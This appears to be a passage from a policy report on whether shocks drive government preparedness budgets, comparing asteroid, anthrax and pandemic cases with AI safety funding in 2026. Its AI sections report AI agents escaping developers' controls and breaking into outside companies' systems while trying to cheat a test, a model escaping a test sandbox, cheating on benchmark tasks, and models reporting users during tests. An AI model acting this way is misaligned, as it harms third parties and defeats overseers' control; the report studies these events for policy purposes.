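Kingdon's model suggests that a shock helps most when a proposal is ready. Shoemaker-Levy 9 is the clearest evidence that readiness is not enough. Specialists had a search plan two years before the impacts and an updated one a year after them, but Chapman complained in 1998 that NASA had done little with either. The anthrax case challenges the model in the opposite way, because biodefense programs were fragmented in 2001 and Congress began providing the money before it passed the main law.

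Congress also had many chances before COVID-19 to learn what was missing from the country's pandemic preparations. It held 167 hearings on emerging infectious diseases, or 6.7 a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *If 167 hearings didn't prepare Congress for the COVID pandemic, what will?* (2022). Ellen Carlin, who studied the hearings, thinks the government already had much of the legal authority it needed. Witnesses had identified areas that needed money, but Congress had not funded them.

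An agency that could receive money to address a risk may not want it. NASA had thousands of employees and a large budget in 1994, but looking for dangerous asteroids was a minor part of its work. Even in May 2025, one full-time civil servant and one contractor oversaw the planetary defense office, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In 2001, by contrast, HHS and the White House both wanted to expand biodefense. Willing officials were not enough after COVID-19, when Congress refused most of what the White House requested.

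Benefits to companies and congressional districts better explain why programs last than how they begin. By FY2004, the infectious disease institute NIAID had funded eight regional research centers and 11 high-containment laboratories, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. These gave universities around the country a reason to defend biodefense funding. But most of those universities benefited only because the funding had increased, so they could not have caused the increase. The order was different for DART, since the laboratory in Maryland needed work before Congress funded the spacecraft.

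COVID-19 suggests that organized beneficiaries are not sufficient. Drug companies and health departments already depended on federal preparedness money, and some campaigned for more. For example, the *PAHPA Position Paper* (2023) from Emergent BioSolutions, which sells medical countermeasures to the government, cited a 47 to 57 percent chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within 25 years.

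Even among programs that pay companies, BARDA's own budget line grew much faster than prices, but Project BioShield's did not. One possible reason is that Congress favored what had worked. Sharfstein and Lurie trace the quick development of COVID-19 vaccines partly to earlier spending on countermeasures, while CDC's first test failed and health departments struggled with old data systems.

### Exhaustion, distrust and past spending

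Exhaustion could explain part of what happened after COVID-19, but it cannot explain why shocks in general fail to bring money. Neither asteroid event required a national response, so neither could have caused exhaustion. H1N1, Ebola and Zika demanded far less of the public than COVID-19 did, and they also produced no lasting increase in CDC's core budget.

Partisan division better fits the contrast between the responses to the anthrax letters and to COVID-19. Congress passed the 2002 bioterrorism law almost unanimously. According to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024), 19 Republicans in Congress opposed renewing the main preparedness law in 2023 without major reforms, and wanted its funding returned to pre-COVID-19 levels. Sharfstein and Lurie report that legislatures in more than 20 states reduced health departments' emergency powers.

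But distrust among Republicans cannot explain why Democrats shrank their own pandemic plan in 2021. Support from both parties doesn't guarantee funding either. Members of both parties pressed NASA to search for asteroids in 1998, when the agency was spending $3 million a year on the search. Watson and Watson found that many health security programs had lost substantial funding over the previous decade despite bipartisan support, and expected total funding to fall by almost $800 million in FY2017.

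Past spending may have made it harder to argue for more money after COVID-19. In 2001, supporters of biodefense could blame weak defenses on a lack of funding. By 2020, the government had spent tens of billions of dollars on preparedness, and an international index published in October 2019 had ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100. Critics could reasonably ask what the money had bought. However, almost nothing had been spent on the asteroid search by 1994, and its funding still took about four years to increase.

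### How much four cases can show

Of the four shocks, only the anthrax letters were quickly followed by a large and lasting budget increase, so anything else unique to that case will seem to explain the increase. Suppose that eight possible causes have no real effect, and that a coin toss decides whether each one is present in each case. The chance that a given one appears only in the anthrax case is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40 percent.

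The shocks also overlap with other events, such as September 11 and the automatic budget cuts of 2013. All four cases involve the same government, with its unusual division between emergency and regular money. Another country might respond differently to the same events.

Neither the severity of a shock nor a low price explains preparedness budgets. Having a plan ready may help but clearly isn't enough. Exhaustion and partisan distrust are plausible explanations for the budget response to COVID-19 in particular. A human enemy and easy access to emergency money are plausible reasons for the first large increase after the anthrax letters, and organized beneficiaries probably helped to preserve it. The effect of having an enemy can't be separated from the effect of September 11 in these cases. A deadly biological attack in a country that was not already mobilizing against terrorism would be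 a better test.

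## What has moved public money for AI safety so far?

Governments began funding institutes for AI safety in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public how quickly AI was improving but before AI had caused any disaster. Britain started with £100 million. The United States founded a similar institute and has given it no more than about $10 million a year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organizations' systems without being told to. Members of Congress proposed several bills in response, but none had become law by early December, and the American institute's budget had not grown.

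### Money after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people signed up within a week. Politicians learned of it at the same time as their voters, as they would with an earthquake. But a focusing event must also do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The release did no obvious harm, and it seems too generous to say that it revealed the possibility of future harm. Pictures of Jupiter in 1994 showed the kind of damage an impact could do, while people who saw a chatbot write passable essays still had to work out for themselves what a much stronger system might do.

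Britain acted first. On April 24, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the government promised £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such products. Ministers modeled it on the taskforce that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines, and at first they talked about both safety and strengthening British industry. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The government promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the need remained. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

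The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress first funded it in March 2024, more than 15 months after ChatGPT appeared, with up to $10 million. In its budget the next month, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for a similar institute. The European Union relied more on regulation. It had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the version it passed in 2024 included rules for general-purpose models.

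ChatGPT was probably the main reason these institutes appeared when they did. Neither Britain nor the United States previously had a public body dedicated to testing the most advanced general-purpose models, so the money did not simply continue an earlier trend. But ChatGPT's effect is hard to isolate from other events and motives. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and about a week later prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems. The British government also wanted a larger share of a growing industry. ChatGPT's success made both the warnings and the commercial opportunity more prominent.

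The budgets of the American and British AI safety institutes are still far apart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, puts the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The American economy is roughly eight times as large as the British one, so Britain is spending about 60 times as large a share of its national income on its institute as the US is.

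This comparison leaves out other American spending on AI safety, some of which may be secret. In June 2026, for example, President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified process for evaluating the hacking abilities of advanced models. Any money for this process could be in intelligence agencies' budgets.

### The American center before July 2026

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The table shows the main amounts that Congress provided, or that officials and legislators proposed, for the institute before the July incidents.

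| Step | When | Amount for the center | Supplies money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 appropriation | March 2024 | Up to $10 million | Yes |
| FY2026 appropriation | January 2026 | Up to $10 million | Yes |
| FY2027 budget request | April 2026 | $28 million | No |
| House authorization bill | June 2026 | $20 million a year, FY2027–FY2032 | No |
| Amendment to that bill, withdrawn | June 2026 | $100 million a year | No |

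In its FY2026 instructions, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million through the center. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million, as long as it still spent at least $55 million on this work overall.

The FY2027 request would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The $11 million is slightly above the limit that Congress set, possibly because NIST added a little money from elsewhere in its budget. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The center's budget would rise from about 1.3 percent of the laboratory total to 3.8 percent. Even then, it would have about a third as much money as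 the British institute.

The July incidents cannot explain this increase, because the White House sent the request to Congress in April 2026 and OpenAI did not disclose its incident until July 21. NIST's detailed version of the request refers to a notice that the agency sent to Congress on April 8, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) had published a report on the FY2027 appropriations by April 30. If Congress provides the $28 million, crediting the incidents would repeat the mistake of crediting the Chelyabinsk meteor with an increase that officials had probably already decided on.

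Anthropic's introduction of Mythos in April is a slightly better candidate. The model's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems alarmed security officials and financial regulators. But the White House normally settles its budget figures around the end of the previous year. This request was about two months late, so officials could have changed a small item at the last minute, though there is no sign that they did.

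NIST's reasons were mostly about competition. Gates and Szakal put innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and "dominance over foreign competitors" first. They then listed testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and analysis of Chinese models. NASA's asteroid search also grew when it served something the White House already wanted, a destination for astronauts.

Advocates used similar arguments. On April 21, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations urged House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups. In their letter, they called NIST's work essential to American leadership in AI and wrote more briefly about protecting the public from harm. They did not request a specific amount.

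On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year. That is less than the White House had requested for FY2027. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount and promised to settle it later.

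Less than four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, supporters had an organization, a bill and backing from both parties, but no agreed cost estimate. Advocates of the asteroid search were better placed after 2010, when the National Research Council gave them an outside estimate of the cost. An agreed estimate might have helped the center's supporters turn the attention that came in July into a specific request for money.

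### Were the July incidents a focusing event?

The incidents fit most of the classic definition of a focusing event. They were sudden, nothing quite like them had happened in public before, and officials seem to have learned of them at about the same time as everyone else. Hugging Face, an AI model host and one of the victims, disclosed its break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, and that Senator Mark Warner spoke with OpenAI employees after the announcement. Anthropic disclosed before the end of July that its agents had entered the systems of three companies.

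It is harder to say who suffered or felt threatened. The direct victims were a handful of companies. Almost every organization with a computer network could imagine being next, but such a broad group has no obvious spokesman, unlike the fishermen and coastal towns harmed by an oil spill. Accounts of the incidents describe damage to security and trust but no injuries or deaths. The incidents mattered mainly because stronger systems might do much more harm.

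As the year went on, it became more doubtful that AI incidents were rare. At a Senate hearing in September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the number of AI-related cyber incidents was accelerating, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies might never report many of them (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). More incidents would make it harder to test the effect of a single shock. They might also do more to change policy, since research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that openings for action usually come from repeated experience of a problem.

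Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that AI security experts had sometimes said only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would force governments to act. The comparison is less encouraging than it may sound because, like that accident, a break-in by an AI agent produces no memorable pictures, and people can read it either as proof of a dangerous technology or as an ordinary failure of laboratory security. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher they interviewed, suspected the latter.

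US policy was also changing before July. Trump's June order invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but barred its own use as a basis for mandatory licensing. Later that week the government put temporary export controls on two Anthropic models, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. It also asked OpenAI to hold back the initial release of a model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation on its own, but that US regulators had now had several such alarms. A new rule in late 2026 would therefore not necessarily result from the July incidents.

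### Bills, hearings and a new name

The table sorts what followed into policy and money. The Senate's spending figure is a proposal.

| Month in 2026 | Policy | Money |
|---|---|---|
| July | Bills for a "kill switch" and for outside audits | |
| August | Letters from House Democrats; White House completes a voluntary testing framework | |
| September | Senate negotiations stall; executive order and industry accord; Senate hearing | |
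| October | Liability bill; Senator Cantwell's principles for regulation; center's new name in use | FY2027 begins on temporary funding |
| November | Draft guidance on testing AI | Senate draft includes $1.1 billion for all of NIST |
| Early December | Three bills for a new regulator; deadline for companies to hire auditors | |

The first bills came within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". A bipartisan group of six House members proposed requiring independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a position to oversee AI security.

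Before OpenAI's announcement, Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency. He later cited the incident as a reason for it. Kingdon expects policy entrepreneurs to use shocks this way. The speed of the House bills also suggests, but does not prove, that their sponsors had already been working on them.

*US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 10 that the proposals had not advanced in Congress. That day, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, asking about their safety controls and calling for hearings. Three days earlier, Trump had complained that members of Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it when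 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

The Senate's attempt at a bipartisan bill lost momentum within three weeks:

- **September 10:** Senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- **September 11:** They disagreed about how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported the next day.
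- **September 14–15:** Details of the draft emerged. It would impose a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that it would override state AI laws.
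- **September 16:** The chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
- **September 29:** The talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The reported provisions concerned what the government could demand from companies and whether states could set their own rules. The negotiations did not focus on a larger budget for the center, though that would probably have been easier to agree on, since a House committee had just unanimously supported the center.

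The White House announced an executive order and an agreement with AI companies on September 29. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents on September 30. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

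Much of the hearing was about who should pay for damage caused by AI. Hawley argued that companies should pay for whatever their systems break. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability for serious harm, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness or intent. By October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Other senators worried that strict rules would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, but Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that heavily restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

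One witness, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos, told senators that many small and midsize utilities lack the staff and funding to monitor their networks, a problem that public money could help solve. If Congress pays for better defenses against AI agents, some of the money may go to utilities through cybersecurity programs and would not appear in AI safety budgets.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released regulatory principles on October 7 that included a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). By then the White House had started using "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and the center that might do such testing had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center has had three names in three years,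 and its allocation from Congress has stayed at $10 million.

In November, AP described the center as a tiny unit without a permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired that person within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also running the center. The center had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It was still publishing other documents, and on November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the center's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

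The center was also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had invited those two to help manage the center about six months earlier, so the change began before July. Some critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings. Others thought its new position could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The center has a much smaller budget than the British institute, but its problems in 2026 also included the lack of a director, which more money alone would not have fixed.

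In early December, members of Congress proposed much more ambitious laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would organize evaluations of advanced AI and could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stricter state laws, although the draft that senators discussed in September would have.

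A new regulator would need a budget, and the law creating it might not provide the money, as happened with the 2005 asteroid survey act. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Many of the other proposals would cost the government little because companies would pay for most of them. For example, the White House's "SI Force" has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and liability would make companies pay for damage. If these measures worked, AI could become safer with almost no change in public spending. The budget is therefore an incomplete measure of the response to the July incidents, as it was for the 1989 geomagnetic storm.

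A government that relies on private auditors would still need public money to pay for enough experts to judge their work. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that victims of an attack can use powerful open models to defend themselves, so governments that restrict those models will take on a duty to provide some of that defense. That could eventually cost far more than testing models does.

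### The FY2027 spending bills

The House and Senate bills for FY2027 give no clear sign that the incidents raised spending. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its bill on May 15, two months before the incidents. The bill would provide $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programs, about $4 million less than the White House requested. NIST could fund a larger center with that amount, but only by cutting other research more deeply.

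Senators had more time to react to OpenAI's disclosure. Their committee published its draft on November 12, almost four months later, after what *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) calls a long delay. But senators may have settled much of the draft earlier. Its first page still gives June as the month when the committee would report the bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

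The Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among several fields in which the United States should lead. It does not mention the center, but this is weak evidence about its funding because such summaries rarely list items of $10 million or $28 million. In FY2026, Congress set the center's limit in the detailed statement accompanying the law.

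The overview in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also omits the center and the July incidents. It presents AI research at NIST and other agencies as a way to make the country more competitive. Officials who wanted credit for responding to a famous event would have had reason to mention it there. However, the overview introduces an $81 billion bill that also funds prisons, weather satellites and the census, so the omission doesn't show what senators decided about the center. Neither the summary nor the overview shows how much of the $1.1 billion the center would receive.

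Neither chamber's bill has become law, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels in November as unsettled. Under the continuing resolution, the center can expect about as much as it received in FY2026, and the requested increase has to wait. None of the responses to the incidents listed above is a supplemental appropriation.

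It is unclear whether Britain or the EU has raised its AI safety budget because of the incidents. AP's November comparison gives the approximate size of the British budget but not how it changed after July. Both governments also plan spending years ahead. In June 2025 Britain set its departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29, and the EU's current long-term budget runs until the end of 2027. Officials could still move a few tens of millions of pounds or euros between programs without much difficulty, but an unchanged total at the end of 2026 would not show that either government had ignored the danger.

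### How soon could the money follow?

The lack of new American money for AI safety so far is evidence only against the fastest kind of response. Emergency money for biodefense came about three months after the first confirmed anthrax case, but Congress could take it from a large sum it had already approved after September 11. Supporters of AI safety have no such fund to draw on.

The final FY2027 appropriations are Congress's first real opportunity to respond to the incidents with funding. An increase to $28 million would be weak evidence that the incidents had an effect, because the White House had requested that amount before they happened. The incidents might have protected the increase from cuts, but showing this would take evidence from the negotiations, such as an appropriator who opposed the money in May and changed position after July. A much larger amount would be better evidence,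 particularly if Congress cited the incidents as the reason. Even $100 million would not be conclusive, since Obernolte had already suggested that amount in June.

The White House can first respond to the incidents in its FY2028 budget request, due in February 2027. NIST was already preparing its part in June 2026, but agencies do not send their proposals to the White House budget office until September. Officials therefore had several weeks to revise them after OpenAI's disclosure, and could make further changes in the fall. If they request much more than $28 million and explain that AI agents have escaped their developers' control, the incidents probably influenced the budget. If they request the same amount or less, the incidents probably did not persuade the White House to spend more through the center, though it might still spend more elsewhere. Money from that request would arrive in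 October 2027 at the earliest, about 15 months after the incidents, and the five-year test cannot be applied until the FY2031 budget.

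## Will AI safety funding wait for a comparable shock?

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes before AI had caused a disaster, but larger and more lasting budgets might still depend on one. People who worry about AI disagree about this, and those who doubt that a shock will bring the money have to persuade governments now instead of planning around one.

### Four views of warning shots

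The most pessimistic view is that governments will act only after AI has done serious harm. An AI catastrophe is still abstract to most politicians, while the costs of preventing one are immediate and would fall partly on a powerful industry. Perhaps only deaths or enormous losses could persuade governments to accept those costs. The security experts who expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI" held a version of this view.

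Congress spent billions on year-2000 computer repairs and, in 2005, on pandemic flu preparations before the harm it feared had occurred. Governments have also set up AI safety institutes without waiting for a disaster. These cases count against the idea that AI safety funding will wait for a comparable shock. But the American institute's budget is tiny, and the flu money came after people had died abroad. A pessimist could fairly reply that governments spend a little before a disaster and much more after it.

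A more hopeful view is that concern can build without a disaster. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. People may fear AI because it threatens their jobs, or because researchers and campaigners explain the danger well. Leaders might also take an AI catastrophe as seriously as a possible war, because it could kill them.

The nuclear example is awkward because the US government responded to the danger by building the bomb. Political interest in AI safety can also fall. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the AI Action Summit in Paris in early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety".

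Interest has risen again since then. In November 2026, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, started a caucus on AI safety (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But one of its leaders cited the July break-ins as a reason for starting it, so the caucus is not evidence that concern grows without incidents.

Other people expect warning shots to achieve little, because each one is easy to explain away. A warning shot stops short of catastrophe, so people can disagree about whether the world had a narrow escape or the safeguards worked. The cause may also be unclear. Suppose an AI system that helps run a power grid causes a blackout. The power company might first blame a faulty update, and newspapers might blame old equipment. By the time investigators identify the AI's role, most people may have stopped following the story.

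Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, make a similar case in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that around 2010, some people predicted the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the response "a collective shrug".

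The July incidents drew a stronger reaction. On August 3, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published that month. Officials can therefore recognize an AI incident as a warning, but no new money has followed so far.

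The last view is that shocks help mainly those who have prepared for them. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on two treaties on warning and helping each other after nuclear accidents. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and members on both sides of the Cold War.

Yudkowsky and Soares think prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They cite the aftermath of September 11, when the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

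Preparation had a smaller effect in August 2026. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Having a bill to amend saved time, but the bill had not become law by early December.

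This last view fits the earlier cases best, as long as it claims only that preparation improves the odds of funding. Shoemaker-Levy 9 brought no quick money even though a search plan was ready. People also tend to remember the plans that were taken up after a crisis and forget those that never were. But much of the preparation, unlike waiting, would be useful even if no shock came.

### Do AI failures come in many sizes?

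Small asteroids hit Earth far more often than large ones, so a country will probably see several events like Chelyabinsk before it faces something much worse. People who count on an AI warning shot assume that AI failures follow a similar pattern.

Small AI failures are common. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites tests by the nonprofit METR. On METR's hardest tasks, at least one in six of the leading models' successes involved cheating.

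More serious incidents also came before July. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
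- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and, without instructions, posted on public web pages.
- On July 1, the security company Sysdig described what may be the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish.

The first of these led to a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and the others drew little official response. The essay suggests that the July incidents had more effect because the companies stressed the incidents' importance. By contrast, Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's incident was also more serious, since its models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it against another company. Officials may also have needed several warnings before reacting.

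The comparison between AI and asteroids is weaker for large disasters. Large and small impacts follow the same physics, and their frequency barely changes over centuries, so astronomers can learn about large impacts from small ones. AI companies release new models every few months, so past failures mostly involve systems that are out of date.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the damage would grow in proportion to ability. They argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI systems might fail in minor ways until one was capable enough to evade control completely, in which case there would be few or no medium-sized disasters. Nobody knows whether this is right, but it is a good reason not to assume that many small incidents mean larger warnings will follow.

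Incidents inside companies can also stay secret, whereas astronomers in many countries can track the same asteroid. CNAS reports that OpenAI apparently did not learn that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, notes that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those that affect only their own systems.

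### Would a shock reveal the danger that matters?

A disaster could draw attention to the wrong danger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear AI disaster to come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the real problem was bad users, and that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Governments might then pay for vaccines and customer screening, which would be useful but would not help control an AI acting on its own.

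It might even be unclear whether AI had contributed to the disaster. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, and proving that a chatbot had helped someone design a virus could be even harder. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a laboratory leak should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research was continuing with few restrictions worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

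Earlier shocks were also imperfect guides. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk was smaller than those NASA was looking for, and the anthrax letters probably came from an American scientist.

The July incidents were closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, though milder. AI agents escaped their developers' controls and attacked outsiders without being told to. A fairly weak system can therefore reveal this kind of danger. But OpenAI's models were only trying to cheat on a test, which makes their escape easier to dismiss.

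### Money that companies and donors already spend

AI companies employ safety researchers and work with outside testers, and private donors pay for research and policy work. For example, Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, supported *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a CNAS report that proposes a larger federal testing center. Protection from asteroids has no comparable industry behind it, so it depends much more on governments.

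Private money reduces the need for public spending on AI safety but does not remove it. CNAS worries that companies racing to release better models will spend too little on slow research into controlling them. It cites a projection that leading US companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

Being open about problems can also hurt a company. Egan and colleagues describe how Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities during tests. Other researchers later found similar behavior in competitors' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test its models for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. Some of those tests need classified information, so donors cannot simply pay someone else to do them.

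In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reply to the argument that private organizations could govern AI by themselves. They point out that the leading proposals for private regulators depend on a capable public office to license and supervise those regulators.

Experts for such an office are expensive because companies also want to hire them. The highest-paid AI evaluation position in NIST's FY2025 budget proposal had a salary of $164,000. In November 2025, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a role on its evaluation team.

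### A shock could pay for a race

After a shock, a government might decide that the best defense against dangerous AI is more powerful AI of its own. In cybersecurity this is partly true, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. A successful attack could also convince military leaders that their country had fallen behind. NIST already cites competition with other countries as one reason for requesting a larger testing center.

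The growth of biodefense after the anthrax letters gave many more people access to dangerous germs. Spending on more capable AI could have a similar effect on a larger scale.

Egan and colleagues worry more about the opposite reaction, that a serious accident would turn the public against AI and delay its benefits, as they think Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. A single disaster could easily bring both more money for military AI and stricter rules for companies. A larger "AI security" budget would therefore be weak evidence of more safety funding unless it listed research on controlling AI separately from the development of more capable systems.

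### A simple model of waiting

A simple calculation with invented inputs can illustrate the risk of waiting for a shock. Suppose shocks that change budgets arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per year, and catastrophes at a rate of *c* per year. After a shock, a program needs *L* years before it works.

The chance that a shock comes before the first catastrophe is *a*/(*a* + *c*). The chance that no catastrophe happens during the following *L* years is e^(−*cL*). Waiting succeeds only if both happen, so its chance of success is:

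*a*/(*a* + *c*) × e^(−*cL*)

Suppose such a shock occurs every two years on average (*a* = 0.5), a catastrophe occurs every 20 years on average (*c* = 0.05), and a program takes three years. The chance of success is then 0.909 × 0.861, or about 78 percent. But many shocks lead to no new funding. If only one in five does, *a* falls to 0.1 and the chance of success to about 57 percent.

*c* is 0.05 throughout the table. The last row gives the chance for a program that starts now, which only has to be finished before a catastrophe happens.

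| | 1 year to build | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait; every shock moves money | 86% | 78% | 55% |
| Wait; two in five do | 76% | 69% | 49% |
| Wait; one in five does | 63% | 57% | 40% |
| Start now | 95% | 86% | 61% |

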